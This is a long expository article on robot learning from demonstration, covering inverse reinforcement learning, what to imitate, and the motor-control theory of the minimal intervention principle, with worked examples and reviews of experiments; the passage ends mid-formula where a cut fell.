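# Inferring which aspects of a human demonstration reflect intent

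## What a demonstration shows beyond what was meant

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task by showing it the task instead of writing a program. The teacher may guide a robot's arm through the motion by hand, steer it with a joystick, or perform the task in front of cameras. Calinon, in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)*, describes the aim as letting people who know a job reprogram a robot without expertise in robot programming. Manufacturers took an interest in the early 1980s. Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008) recount in *Robot Programming by Demonstration* that in the first systems, an operator drove the arm by remote control, the machine stored positions and forces, and software divided the recording into subgoals for the robot to run through again. Human motion varies and sensors are noisy, so engineers needed a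 way to merge several recordings of the same job. The field gradually moved from copying movements to generalising across sets of them.

A demonstration is a recording of a person performing a task once, given to a learner as an example. It contains far more than the person meant to show. Someone who carries coffee to a colleague wants it to arrive still in the cup, but the recording also shows which hand they used, a detour around a chair, their usual walking speed and whatever else was in the room that day. The demonstrator's intent is only what they were trying to achieve or preserve, so the learner has to decide what to keep in order to generalise.

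A feature is a measurable property of a demonstration, such as the tilt of a cup or its distance from a laptop. It is task-relevant if the demonstrator's objective depends on it and incidental if it does not, but recordings don't label which features are which.

### The question of what to imitate

By the early 2000s roboticists called this problem "what to imitate". Breazeal and Scassellati (2002), in *Robots that imitate humans*, ask how a robot could tell which of a teacher's actions are relevant to the task, which are part of the act of instructing, and which are circumstantial. In their example of a person painting a wall, a robot could copy the surface form by swinging its arm along a similar path, and might even touch a brush or a wall, without understanding what the brush is for. *What to imitate?* (2009), the introduction to one part of a volume on social learning, places the question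 among that field's "big five" problems, a list that goes back to Kerstin Dautenhahn and Chrystopher Nehaniv. "How to imitate" is a separate problem. Guenter, Hersch and colleagues (2007), in *Reinforcement learning for imitating constrained reaching movements*, define it as finding a way to reproduce the task with a different body or in a different situation, whereas "what to imitate" means extracting the task's main constraints.

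In *Discovering optimal imitation strategies*, Billard, Epars and colleagues (2004) built a small version of the "what" problem, in which a demonstrator pushed coloured boxes around a table. Each push involved a particular box, direction and hand, any of which could be the point of the lesson. One task was to move a specific box, in any direction and with either hand. Another was to move every box in the same direction, and others fixed the order of the boxes or the choice of hand. The demonstrator repeated each task five times to make the common element stand out. The software then computed what share of the pushes went to the most frequent box, the most frequent direction and so on. For example, if all five pushes moved the green box and four of them went left, the box would score 1 and the direction 0.8.

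Counting does not settle every case, because the same movement can call for different imitations in different circumstances. Carpenter and Call (2007), in *The question of ‘what to imitate’*, describe an actor who pushes a lever with his foot. A robot that has to imitate him might reasonably use its foot too. But if the actor used his foot only because his arms were broken, a robot with working hands might do better to use them.

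### Copying behaviour and inferring an objective

Learners follow two broad strategies. Behaviour cloning fits a function from situations to actions, as one fits a curve to data points. It does not model the demonstrator's purpose, so it fits habits and accidents too. Inverse reinforcement learning, which control engineers call inverse optimal control, infers an objective from the behaviour and then searches for the behaviour that best serves that objective.

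*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares copying an expert's actions with inferring the expert's objective, using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and has only an expert's routes to learn from. A robot that copies the actions learns to turn right at a certain junction, and can fail at a junction the expert never visited. A robot that infers the objective tries to identify what made the expert's routes good, such as higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, and can then choose sensible routes along streets that aren't in the recordings.

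Economists make the same distinction for the same reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax had hardly changed, so past sales offered little basis for predicting what buyers would do under a lower one. Researchers instead estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would act under other tax rates. The method has also worked on a large scale in a Google Maps project, which inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. It requires the extra assumption that people choose as if they were maximising something.

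That "something" can be written as a cost function, a formula that scores behaviour by how far it falls short of the objective, or as a reward function, which is the same formula with the sign reversed. Usually, the function multiplies each feature by a weight, which sets how much that feature counts, and adds up the results. An incidental feature has weight zero, so inferring intent means finding the weights.

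### Five carries of a full cup

Suppose a person carries a full cup along a table five times, past an open laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) opens with a similar scene. The measurements used here are invented. For each carry, they give the cup's largest tilt angle and its shortest distances to the laptop and to the wall. Every carry starts at the end of the table nearest the wall and moves away from the wall.

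| Feature | Carry 1 | Carry 2 | Carry 3 | Carry 4 | Carry 5 | Mean | Sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup tilt (degrees) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Distance from laptop (cm) | 12 | 35 | 20 | 48 | 25 | 28 | 194.5 |
| Distance from wall (cm) | 60 | 61 | 60 | 60 | 61 | 60.4 | 0.3 |

Start with carry 1 alone. Let the cost be

cost = w_tilt × tilt + w_laptop × shortfall,

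where the shortfall is the number of centimetres by which the cup misses a clearance of 50 cm from the laptop. Carry 1 then costs 2·w_tilt + 38·w_laptop. The wider route of carry 4 was also open to the person, at a cost of 3·w_tilt + 2·w_laptop. If the person took the cheaper of the two, then w_tilt is at least 36 times w_laptop, and the learner knows nothing more. Somebody who cares only about spilling fits this, and so does somebody who worries about the laptop but would accept 50 cm less clearance to save one degree of tilt. A negative w_laptop fits too, which describes a person who likes to have the cup near the laptop. So do two weights of zero.

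Comparisons with more routes narrow the range, but they cannot single out one pair of weights, because doubling both leaves every comparison unchanged. Gammelli and colleagues point out that zero weights also fit any demonstration, since they make every behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. Even complete knowledge of how someone behaves in a given setting would not remove it, because adding a bonus for reaching a place and a matching penalty for leaving it does not change the best behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that the reward is not identifiable from behaviour without further structure.

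Taken alone, carry 4 implies the reverse, that w_tilt is at most 36 times w_laptop. Both carries can be optimal only if the two routes tie exactly. It is far more plausible that the person does not always take the best route, and a learner that allows for this can use the differences between carries themselves as evidence.

Sample variance measures those differences. Take each value's distance from the mean, square it, add up the squares and divide by one less than the number of carries:

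s² = Σ(x − mean)² / (n − 1).

The tilts lie 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 degrees from their mean. The squares add up to 1.2, and dividing by 4 gives 0.3. The same sum for the laptop distances is 778, which gives 194.5. (Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes up for the fact that the mean comes from the same five numbers.)

Covariance extends the idea to pairs of features. Instead of squaring one feature's deviation, multiply it by the other feature's deviation in the same carry. The covariance matrix holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else:

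| | Tilt | Laptop | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.3 | 6.75 | 0.05 |
| Laptop | 6.75 | 194.5 | 1.0 |
| Wall | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The 6.75 is large for these features. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The two carries with 3 degrees of tilt also passed farthest from the laptop. Perhaps a wide curve tips the cup a little. But if tilt and distance were unrelated, the two larger tilts would still fall on the two widest carries one time in ten, so five carries are only weak evidence of a connection. Calinon notes that describing features jointly usually captures the variation in demonstrations better than describing each one separately, because it preserves patterns of coordination like this one.

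### The rule that what stays constant matters

The variances suggest a simple rule, that demonstrators care about whatever they hold steady. Guenter and colleagues read low variability across demonstrations as a sign of relevance to the task, and Billard and colleagues describe the essential components of a skill as "those that remain unchanged". The rule is appealing because it requires only repeated demonstrations, without questions or labels. It also agrees with everyday experience, as in Calinon's remark that dropping a bouillon cube into a pot takes less precision than dropping a sugar cube into a cup. The minimal intervention principle, from the study of movement, supports the rule too, since it predicts that people correct only those deviations that interfere with the task.

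On the five carries, the rule marks tilt as task-relevant, which is surely right for a full cup. It also marks the laptop as incidental and the wall as task-relevant, but there is reason to doubt both labels.

The variances of different features cannot be compared directly when their units differ. The laptop distance has a variance of 194.5 square centimetres and the cup's tilt has a variance of 0.3 square degrees, but if the distance is measured in metres, its variance drops to 0.019, well below that of the tilt. Dividing each spread by its mean helps little. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 23 per cent of the mean for tilt and 0.9 per cent for the wall measurement, so the tilt now looks far less steady. But if the cup's angle is measured from the tabletop instead of the vertical, its mean becomes 87.6 degrees, its relative spread falls to 0.6 per cent, and the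 order reverses again. The scores in the box-pushing experiment have a related flaw. The more frequent of two hands must account for at least half the pushes, while the most frequent of eight directions could account for as little as an eighth. Merker and colleagues conclude that a raw variance means little by itself, because what counts as high depends on the feature's natural scale, the environment and how much the task varies anyway. A learner needs to know how much each feature would have varied if nobody had been controlling it.

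The cup's closest distance to the wall varies little, but it would vary just as little if the demonstrator had never noticed the wall. The cup is closest at the start of each carry, which is about 60 cm from the wall because the table stands there and nobody moved it. The Danish car tax was uninformative in the same way, because a quantity that never changes gives no evidence of how people would respond if it did. Merker and colleagues mention obstacles at the edge of a robot's workspace as another case, since an ordinary demonstration may give the teacher no occasion to show how to handle them.

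The laptop distance has the opposite problem. It ranges from 12 to 48 cm, as one would expect from a person who does not care about the laptop, but also from one who does care and was watching the brim of the cup. Telling these two people apart is a research problem in its own right. Low variance is a good sign that someone is aiming at a particular value, but many ordinary requirements are limits, which variance is badly suited to detect. For example, the demonstrator may only want the cup to stay at least 10 cm from the laptop. All five carries satisfy that requirement, and the distance can vary freely above 10 cm.

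Mistakes of either sort affect what the robot does. A robot that has learned a weight of zero for the laptop will keep the cup level but carry it right beside the keyboard if that is the shortest route. The wall mistake stays hidden until somebody moves the table 40 cm further into the room. A robot that puts a heavy weight on being within 60 cm of the wall will then start by carrying the full cup back towards the wall, past the end of the table. A better planner does not help, because it only follows the wrong weights more closely. Testing may not reveal the fault either. Billard and colleagues describe the learned cost function as both a numerical expression of the user's intentions and the measure of how faithfully the robot has reproduced them, so a robot with the wrong weights can pass right beside the keyboard and still get a perfect score.

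## Why people correct some deviations and leave others

We can infer intent from what stays steady across demonstrations only because people control some aspects of a movement more closely than others. Researchers in motor control, the study of how the brain coordinates muscles and joints, noticed this selectivity decades before anyone taught a robot by demonstration, and they now have a mathematical account of it.

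### More joints than the task needs

Nikolai Bernstein, a Soviet physiologist, began by studying hammer strokes, in a paper that *Forward to Bernstein* dates to 1923. *Analysis of Accuracy in Pointing with Redundant Hand-held Tools* recounts that he studied professional blacksmiths striking a chisel and found that the tip of the hammer followed a more consistent path from stroke to stroke than the joints of the arm holding it. If the joints erred independently, their errors would add up from the shoulder to the hammer, and the tip would be the least consistent part. The tip can be steadier than the joints only if their errors cancel, for example when the wrist bends a little further on a stroke where the elbow has bent too little.

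The joints can compensate for one another because there are more of them than the task needs. This is redundancy, which means that many different movements achieve the same goal equally well. *Learning and transfer of complex motor skills in virtual reality* notes that, for pointing, the arm without the hand has 7 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), while a point in space has 3 coordinates. That leaves 4 ways for the arm to change posture while the fingertip stays still. If the task is to touch any point on a line, the person can also choose which point to touch, and can reach each one in countless postures and along countless paths. Carrying a cup down a table likewise leaves a choice both in the goal and in how the arm achieves it.

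People share a typical path for a movement and vary around it, and most of the variation does no harm to the goal. Bernstein called practised movement "repetition without repetition", and *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* attributes this variability largely to redundancy. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a recent review, stresses that people reach for a cup of coffee in remarkably similar ways, although they could do it in infinitely many.

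The hammer study has the same problem with units as the five carries of the cup, because the hammer's position is measured in centimetres and the body's posture in angles. Martin, Reimann and Schöner (2019) raise this objection in *A process account of the uncontrolled manifold structure of joint space variance*, and add that Bernstein aligned his recordings at the end of the stroke rather than at the starting posture. They still think his idea holds up, because of a method by John Scholz and Gregor Schöner that expresses everything in joint angles.

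When an arm lies on a table and bends at the shoulder, elbow and wrist, its posture is a point in a space with three axes, one for each angle. The hand's position on the table has only two coordinates, so the postures that put the hand on one spot form a curve in that space. This curve is the uncontrolled manifold for the hand's position. (A manifold is a curve, a surface or their counterpart in more dimensions.) The researcher records the angles at the same stage of many repetitions and finds the mean posture. Each repetition deviates from that mean partly along the curve, which leaves the hand where it is, and partly across it, which moves the hand. If the variance per dimension is larger along the curve than across it, the person was stabilising the hand.

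Martin and colleagues report that this pattern has appeared in many settings and kinds of movement. To use the method, however, the researcher first has to propose candidates for what the person controls, each of which has its own manifold.

### Planning one path and following it

An older family of models splits movement into two stages. A planner picks one of the trajectories that would reach the goal, and a tracker then pushes the limb back whenever it strays. Researchers proposed different rules for picking the trajectory, such as making the hand's path or the joint torques as smooth as possible. Engineers often build robots with a separate planner and tracker.

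Somebody reaching for a cup needs their fingers to arrive at the handle, but it hardly matters where their elbow is halfway through the reach. Once the planner has replaced the goal with a complete trajectory, the tracker has no basis for treating errors in the elbow's position differently from errors in the fingers' position. Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, argue that two kinds of observation contradict this account. Movements vary more from trial to trial in directions that don't affect the goal, and when an experimenter pushes a limb off course, people still reach the goal without returning to the original path. Whatever guides a movement while it is under way must therefore distinguish the details that matter from the rest, and a trajectory alone doesn't contain the information needed to do this.

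Evidence from joint angles alone counts against a fixed plan for every joint, but it cannot rule out a fixed plan for the hand. Martin and colleagues built a model that plans a path for the hand and then converts it into joint commands. When they added noise, the model also produced more variance along the uncontrolled manifold than across it. This was partly because commands that move the hand were separate from commands that only change posture, and partly because the posture commands adjusted to the posture the arm had actually reached. Ruling out a fixed plan for the hand requires testing whether people also correct deviations in the hand's path selectively.

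### What counts as redundant, and what counts as a correction

Todorov and Jordan explain human movement without a planned trajectory. They apply optimal feedback control, a theory in which people correct movements as they unfold, in the way that best balances success at the task against effort and noise. The brain finds a control law, a rule that gives a command for every state the body might be in, and the typical path is the average of what this rule produces. Because the brain doesn't have to choose the details in advance, a person can take advantage of a chance deviation that makes the rest of the task easier.

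The central quantity is the optimal cost-to-go, v\*(t, x). It is the expected cost from time t to the end of the movement if the body is in state x at time t and the person acts optimally from then on. The state includes positions and velocities, and in realistic models also muscle forces.

Let x̄ be the average state at some moment and Δx the deviation from it on one particular trial. The deviation changes the cost-to-go by

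Δv\* = v\*(x̄ + Δx) − v\*(x̄),

and Todorov and Jordan call it redundant if Δv\* is zero. They need this definition because geometry settles the matter only at the end of a reach, when all postures with the fingertip on the target are equivalent. Halfway there, the fingertip isn't on the target in any of them. Two halfway postures are equivalent if the rest of the job is equally costly from both.

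To define a correction, they separate what the body would do anyway from what the command adds. Call the movement that the command adds ẋᵤ. Then

corr(Δx) = −ẋᵤ · Δx.

This number is positive if the command pushes against the deviation and negative if it pushes the deviation further. The minimal intervention principle predicts that corr is zero wherever Δv\* is zero.

### Two hands that must keep a sum

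A small invented task shows the principle at work. Two hands rest on a rail, and p₁ and p₂ are their distances in centimetres to the right of two marks. The person has to keep p₁ + p₂ at zero for a long time. If one hand drifts 2 cm to the right and the other 2 cm to the left, no harm is done. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

s = (p₁ + p₂)/√2, d = (p₁ − p₂)/√2.

The task depends on s and not on d. Dividing by √2 preserves distances, so if each hand receives independent noise of variance 1 per step, s and d do too. At every step,

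next s = s + u + noise, next d = d + v + noise,

where u and v are the person's commands, and the cost of the step is s² + u² + v².

The cost does not include the difference d. A command v only adds v² to the cost, so the best v is always zero. The variances of independent noise add up, so d has a variance of 1 cm² after one step and 20 cm² after 20 steps. The standard deviation after 20 steps is about 4.5 cm.

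For s, suppose that the cost-to-go is S·s² plus a constant for noise still to come, where S is a number to be found. A person at s pays s² now, pays u² for the command, and arrives at about s + u, from where the cost-to-go is S(s + u)². The best command therefore minimises

u² + S(s + u)².

Setting the derivative 2u + 2S(s + u) to zero gives u = −[S/(1 + S)]·s, and substituting this reduces the expression to [S/(1 + S)]·s². Adding the s² penalty that the person has already incurred must give S·s² again, so S = 1 + S/(1 + S), which simplifies to S² = S + 1. The positive solution is S ≈ 1.618, so the gain S/(1 + S), the share of the deviation that the person removes at each step, is about 0.618.

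The simulations in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (Todorov and Jordan, 2002) use a larger version of this calculation, with matrices in place of S and the gain. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the movement. In the two-hand task with a fixed end, the last correction has a gain of 0.5, the one before it 0.6 and the one before that 0.615, so the gain is close to 0.618 for almost the whole movement.

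Each correction leaves 0.382 of the deviation, and then new noise adds variance 1. Variance scales with the square of the remaining fraction, so the variance V of s settles where V = 0.382²·V + 1. That gives V = 1/(1 − 0.146) = 1.17, compared with 20 for d.

In this task, Δv\* equals 1.618·s² and corr equals 0.618·s². Both are zero whenever s is zero, no matter how large d is. The line s = 0 is the uncontrolled manifold.

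Suppose the hands are at +3 and −1, so their sum is 2. The optimal command moves both hands 0.618 cm to the left, to 2.38 and −1.62. This cuts the sum to 0.76 but moves the second hand further from its own mark. A person who tried to hold each hand at its mark with the same gain would move the first hand 1.85 cm to the left and the second 0.62 cm to the right. The sum would again be 0.76, but the squared effort would be 3.82 instead of 0.76.

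After 20 steps, each hand has a variance of 10.6, the average of 1.17 and 20. Anyone who measured the hands separately would think the person careless, because the control shows up only in the correlation between them, which is −0.89. *Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* reports one laboratory version of the task, in which both hands steered a single cursor placed at their average position. People's corrections changed as the theory predicts.

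### The price of a correction

Todorov and Jordan name two of the drawbacks that rule out correcting d. A correction takes effort, and it may also add noise. Signal-dependent noise is random error in movement that grows with the size of the motor command. Wolpert Lab, which built a theory of movement on this kind of noise, gives the spread of darts around a bullseye as an example of variability caused by motor noise in its summary *Motor planning*.

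Both costs appear in the general form of the optimal command:

command = −Z⁻¹ Bᵀ v\*ₓ, with Z = R + Σ Cᵢᵀ v\*ₓₓ Cᵢ.

Here v\*ₓ is the slope of the cost-to-go, v\*ₓₓ is its curvature, and B describes how commands move the body. The command pushes the body toward states with a lower cost-to-go, and Z determines how strongly. Z has two parts: R, the penalty on effort, and a sum that measures how much the noise generated by a command would raise the cost-to-go. The matrices Cᵢ describe that noise. Increasing either part of Z weakens the command.

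The link between redundancy and correction follows from this formula. Close to the average state, the slope is roughly g = v\*ₓ + v\*ₓₓΔx. Todorov and Jordan derive

Δv\* ≈ Δx · g and corr ≈ Δx · (BZ⁻¹Bᵀ g).

The same two vectors appear in both expressions. The matrix in the second expression can stretch or shrink g and tilt it by at most a right angle, so people tend to resist deviations that raise the cost-to-go. If g is zero, both expressions are zero.

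This is only a tendency. A strong tilt can leave a particular costly deviation unopposed, and the formula for Δv\* omits the usual factor of ½ on the curvature term. Neither point affects the case that matters most for interpreting demonstrations, where the cost-to-go is completely flat in some direction. Moving in that direction does not change the slope, so the command stays the same.

The two-hand task had only constant noise, so effort alone was enough to make d not worth correcting. Now let each hand's command also add noise with a standard deviation of half the command's size. A command that brings d back makes both hands noisier, and part of that noise ends up in s. The table compares the best control law with one that holds each hand at its mark using the same gain. (That gain is 0.618 with constant noise and falls to 0.585 with the added noise. Figures are rounded.)

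| Noise | What the person corrects | Variance of s | Variance of d after 20 steps | Squared effort per step | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | s only | 1.17 | 20 | 0.45 | 1.62 |
| Constant | Each hand | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 2.07 |
| Constant and signal-dependent | s only | 1.27 | 21 | 0.44 | 1.71 |
| Constant and signal-dependent | Each hand | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.92 | 2.27 |

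Holding both hands still wastes effort, and when noise is signal-dependent rather than constant, it also makes the sum less accurate. Todorov and Jordan prove more generally that shifting weight from the real task to other terms in the cost cannot lower the expected cost of the real task, and usually raises it. This applies to tracking a planned path, which amounts to adding such terms.

It is hard to measure how much each of the two costs matters to people, because both lead to a penalty on squared commands and so predict much the same movements. To separate them, O'Sullivan, Burdet and Diedrichsen (2009), in *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination*, asked 15 people to press with two fingers at once so that the forces added up to a target of 4 to 16 newtons. The random variation in force averaged 0.82 per cent of the mean force for the right index finger and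 1.61 per cent for the left little finger. Based on these averages, a person who cared only about accuracy should produce about 79 per cent of the force with the index finger, since the best shares are inversely proportional to the squares of those percentages. Minimising the sum of squared forces would split the force equally.

The participants divided it much more evenly than accuracy required, even though they earned points for accuracy. In the fitted cost function, effort had about seven times the weight of variability.

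That result makes the theory less dependent on signal-dependent noise, whose physiology is disputed. In *Force variability is mostly not motor noise*, Nagamori, Laine and colleagues (2021) simulated a shin muscle with 200 motor units, each a nerve cell with the muscle fibres it drives. The fibres' twitches merge into a smoother pull as the drive to the muscle increases, so noise from this source should not keep growing with force. They conclude that most of the variability in force comes from elsewhere, including the feedback loops that control it. They also object that modellers treat the amount of noise as a free parameter. Todorov and Jordan did this, setting the noise at 0.4 or 0.5 times the command so that the overall variability roughly matched experiments.

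The minimal intervention principle still holds despite this criticism, because minimizing effort is enough to produce it. The criticism is a bigger problem for inferring intent from variability. Nagamori and colleagues point out that people can adjust their variability, for instance to explore or to sense something better, so some variation may be deliberate rather than left uncorrected.

### Random problems and simulated tasks

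The general derivation holds only for small deviations, and it does not show how the cost-to-go relates to the cost that defines the task or what spread remains after the corrections. Todorov and Jordan therefore studied problems that a computer can solve, in which the body responds linearly to commands, the costs are quadratic, and there is signal-dependent noise and imperfect sensing. They generated 100 such problems at random, computed the best control law for each, and tested 100 random deviations at every time step.

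The change in cost-to-go and the size of the correction were positively correlated at all times. The cost-to-go was also similar in shape to the task cost, and the states varied less in directions where the task cost was larger. Learning from demonstrations depends on this last correlation, because the learner observes the variation and must infer the cost. None of these problems came from a real task, which suggests that the principle does not depend on the details of human arms.

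They then simulated two tasks. In the "difference" task, two objects start 20 cm apart, and two noisy actuators with a feedback delay of 50 milliseconds have to bring them to a stop at the same place, which can be anywhere. The objects always stopped close together, but the place varied a good deal from trial to trial. In the "sum" task, the objects start together and have to stop with their midpoint at zero. The objects and actuators were the same, but now the distance between the final positions varied more than their midpoint. This change would be hard to explain if the spread only reflected how the limbs are built.

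In the via-point task, a single object has to pass through two intermediate targets on an S-shaped route and stop at a third. Its path varied least at the targets and more in between, and a tracker cannot easily reproduce this selectiveness about the hand's own path. When Todorov and Jordan made one intermediate target smaller, by raising its weight in the cost function, the variation at that target fell. Because variance falls as weight rises, an observer may be able to infer the weight from the variance. The object's position can also matter to the task at one moment and be incidental half a second later, and a single variance for the whole movement would hide that change.

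### When the argument holds

The theory assumes that the performer has already found the best control law. O'Sullivan and colleagues state that the nervous system must have explored the task enough to find an optimal solution. A beginner at the two-hand task might instead try to keep both hands still. Then s and d would both have a variance of 1.17, and a learner would conclude that the beginner cares about the difference between the hands as much as the sum.

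The performer must also know how the body, or the machine they are steering, responds to commands. Suppose someone demonstrates the two-hand task with a pair of joysticks, and the machine moves only a third as far as they expect. Their effective gain falls from 0.618 to 0.206, and the variance of s rises from 1.17 to 2.7, although they care about the sum as much as before. Todorov and Jordan extend the theory to such cases by assuming that people keep recalibrating and act optimally given their current beliefs about the dynamics.

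Feedback takes time. If the person sees s one step late, each new disturbance goes uncorrected for a step and the variance of s rises to 2.17. If the whole movement ends before any feedback arrives, the variance of s grows by 1 per step, just as that of d does, and the spread no longer distinguishes them. Todorov and Jordan therefore limit their claim to movements that last longer than the shortest delay between sensing and acting. Carrying a cup easily lasts long enough, but a quick flick of the wrist may not.

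Finally, noise has to push the body in every direction, and it should push about equally hard in each for a fair comparison. If d received noise of variance 0.05 per step instead of 1, its variance after 20 steps would be only 1.0. It would look steadier than s, even though the person corrects s at every step and never corrects d. The distance from the wall in the five carries is an extreme case, because the person had no deviation to correct or ignore.

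## How well human movement fits the theory

The most convincing experiments with people, like Todorov and Jordan's two simulated tasks, keep the movement the same and change the goal, so the build of the limbs cannot explain a change in the spread.

### The same movement with a different goal

Liu and Todorov (2007), in *Evidence for the Flexible Sensorimotor Strategies Predicted by Optimal Feedback Control*, had people reach around an obstacle to touch a board held by a robot. In one experiment, eight people aimed at a bull's-eye, and their touches varied about as much vertically as sideways. In the next, ten people aimed at the middle one of several vertical stripes, so height no longer mattered, and their touches varied significantly more vertically than sideways. The striped board also sank slowly during each reach, and people did not fully follow it down. They could follow a moving board,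 since they made up most of the distance when it suddenly jumped 9 cm to the side.

The two experiments also differed in the obstacle and the sinking of the board, so the shape of the target may not explain the whole change. Still, a learner that applied the simple rule to the striped board would correctly infer that sideways position mattered, because it varied little, and that height did not, because it varied a lot.

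The two-hand experiment in *Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* is a cleaner comparison. Ten people made the same 10 cm reach with both hands on two days. On one day, each hand steered its own cursor to its own target. On the other, both hands steered a single cursor at their average position. In half of the trials, a robot pushed one hand to the left or right. Only the pushed hand corrected when there were two cursors, but with one cursor the other hand was helping by 190 milliseconds into the movement. It still helped when the cursor was invisible during the reach, so the conditions then differed only in what people believed they were steering.

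When nothing pushed the hands, they moved in much the same way under both goals, so an observer who averaged the recordings would have missed the difference. It showed up in the correlation between the hands' end points, which was −0.81 with one cursor and −0.22 with two. If both hands vary equally, the variance of their sum divided by the variance of their difference is

(1 + r)/(1 − r),

where r is the correlation. This gives 0.10 with one cursor and 0.64 with two. A learner that looks at covariances can therefore recover a goal that the average movement conceals. The evidence is weaker if the demonstrator cannot see the result: with the cursor hidden, the correlation for one cursor was only −0.44, and the ratio rises to 0.39.

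Other researchers disturb the arm itself. In *Influence of the behavioral goal and environmental obstacles on rapid feedback responses*, Nashed, Crevecoeur and Scott (2012) applied sudden torques to people's arms in mid-reach, and people corrected for the same push differently depending on the target. But a push also moves the hand, so it is hard to separate the person's response from the push. In *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching*, Keyser, Ramakers and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by vibrating the tendon of the biceps or triceps. Vibration makes a muscle seem longer than it is, so people correct for an error that has not happened. Nine people made 20 cm reaches to a target either 1 cm wide or more than 30 cm wide. In the trials with vibration, a robot held the hand on a straight path and measured how hard the hand pressed sideways.

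People pressed 34 to 37 per cent less hard when the target was wide. The difference appeared about 100 milliseconds after the vibration began, which Keyser and colleagues consider too early for a deliberate response. This supports a weaker form of the minimal intervention principle, because people still corrected sideways position at about two-thirds strength for the wide target, where it hardly mattered.

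The remaining correction has two possible explanations. The fastest reflexes may not depend on the task at all. Or, as Nashed and colleagues proposed, the correction may be worth making because the hand has to come to rest at the target. A sideways motion that the person ignores now will take more effort to stop later. Letting people reach through the target without stopping could distinguish the two explanations, since only the second predicts that the correction would shrink further.

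The reaches without vibration are more troubling for someone who learns from demonstrations. Their end points had a sideways standard deviation of 0.6 cm for the narrow target and 0.9 cm for the wide one. An observer who saw only the wide target, a bar 30 cm long, would see people land within a centimetre or so of the same place and would reasonably conclude that this place mattered. The spread is informative only when compared with the spread of the same movement under another goal, which a robot's teacher seldom demonstrates.

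### Errors that matter and stay uncorrected

The opposite mistake is to read an uncorrected error as a sign of indifference. In another of Liu and Todorov's experiments, seven people moved a pointer 30 cm across a table, and the target sometimes jumped 5 cm at a right angle to the movement. People ended close to the target's new position if it jumped within the first 200 milliseconds, but fell short if it jumped at 300 milliseconds. They had enough time to reach it, since their late corrections lasted about 400 milliseconds and an accurate 5 cm movement takes a little under 300.

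The optimal control law also falls short of the target. Near the end of a reach, it responds less to errors in position and more to velocity, because a strong pull towards the target would make it harder to bring the hand to a stable stop. Large late commands also take effort and add noise that the person has no time to correct. The theory therefore predicts that people who don't have to stop will end up closer to the target. Liu and Todorov tested this with the robot-held board, which people had to touch gently in one condition and could hit hard in the other. After late jumps, people fell short by significantly less when they could hit the board hard, even though those movements were quicker.

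A learner that judged by the late jumps alone would give the target's position too low a weight. How far people fall short also depends on how much they need to stop, so the learner has to estimate the weights on position and stopping together. If it has no feature for stopping, it will attribute the shortfall to carelessness about position.

Uncertainty about the target has a similar effect. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2017), in *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction*, asked 16 people to put a finger on the balance point of a dumbbell on a screen. The balance point was in the middle and easy to find when the disks at the ends were equal, but hard to judge when they were unequal. The cursor showing the finger's position disappeared during the reach. When it reappeared, it was shifted about 0.5 or 1.5 cm to one side in two-thirds of the test trials. People then had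 three seconds to adjust. They didn't notice the shifts, but they corrected 97 per cent of the displacement for equal disks and 84 per cent for unequal ones.

Correcting less had almost no effect on participants' scores, because moving a few more millimetres helps little when someone doesn't know where the target is. The shifts did not significantly lower scores in either condition. Acerbi and colleagues calculate that participants would have lost about one point from an average of 7.4 if they had corrected as little with the equal disks.

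The balance point was the whole purpose of the task in both conditions. The standard deviation of people's answers was 0.40 cm for equal disks and 1.02 cm for unequal ones, so the variance was 6.5 times as large for unequal disks. A learner that treated variance as indifference would conclude that people care much less about balancing dumbbells with unequal disks. But high variance can equally come from a demonstrator who cares about a feature and is unsure of its correct value.

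### Steadiness without a purpose

Low variance has several causes besides intent, including practice. In *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* (2015), Osu, Morishige and colleagues had 17 people move a hand through two or three intermediate targets on the way to a final one, much as in Todorov and Jordan's via-point task. Each person repeated three versions of the task until they had succeeded 50 times at each, which took an average of 106 to 345 attempts, depending on the version.

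At first the paths varied little at the targets and more between them, as the minimal intervention principle predicts. This contrast shrank with practice in all six versions, significantly in five, because variation between the targets fell while variation at them stayed about the same. By the end, the predicted pattern remained at only a few of the midpoints.

Osu and colleagues conclude that the brain gradually settles on one path and then follows it, using feedback only where necessary. Some of the early variation may have come from people trying out different paths. They concede that optimal feedback control could explain the result if the weights in the cost function change with practice, for example if effort comes to count for more. These explanations have different implications for the brain, but under any of them a learner would see a steady path between the targets and wrongly infer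 that the task required it.

Beginners make poor models for teaching by demonstration, but long practice may remove the contrast that a learner relies on. A factory worker who has done the same job for ten years may therefore be one of the least informative people to record.

The experiment also showed that the spread depends on how the recordings are aligned. If one compares them at equal fractions of the movement's duration, the variance mostly follows speed. In some versions it was smallest between two targets, where the hand slowed down, and larger at the targets themselves. Osu and colleagues explain this by small errors of timing. A hand that runs ahead of schedule by a time δ is out of place by its speed times δ, so errors of timing add a variance of

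speed² × (variance of δ).

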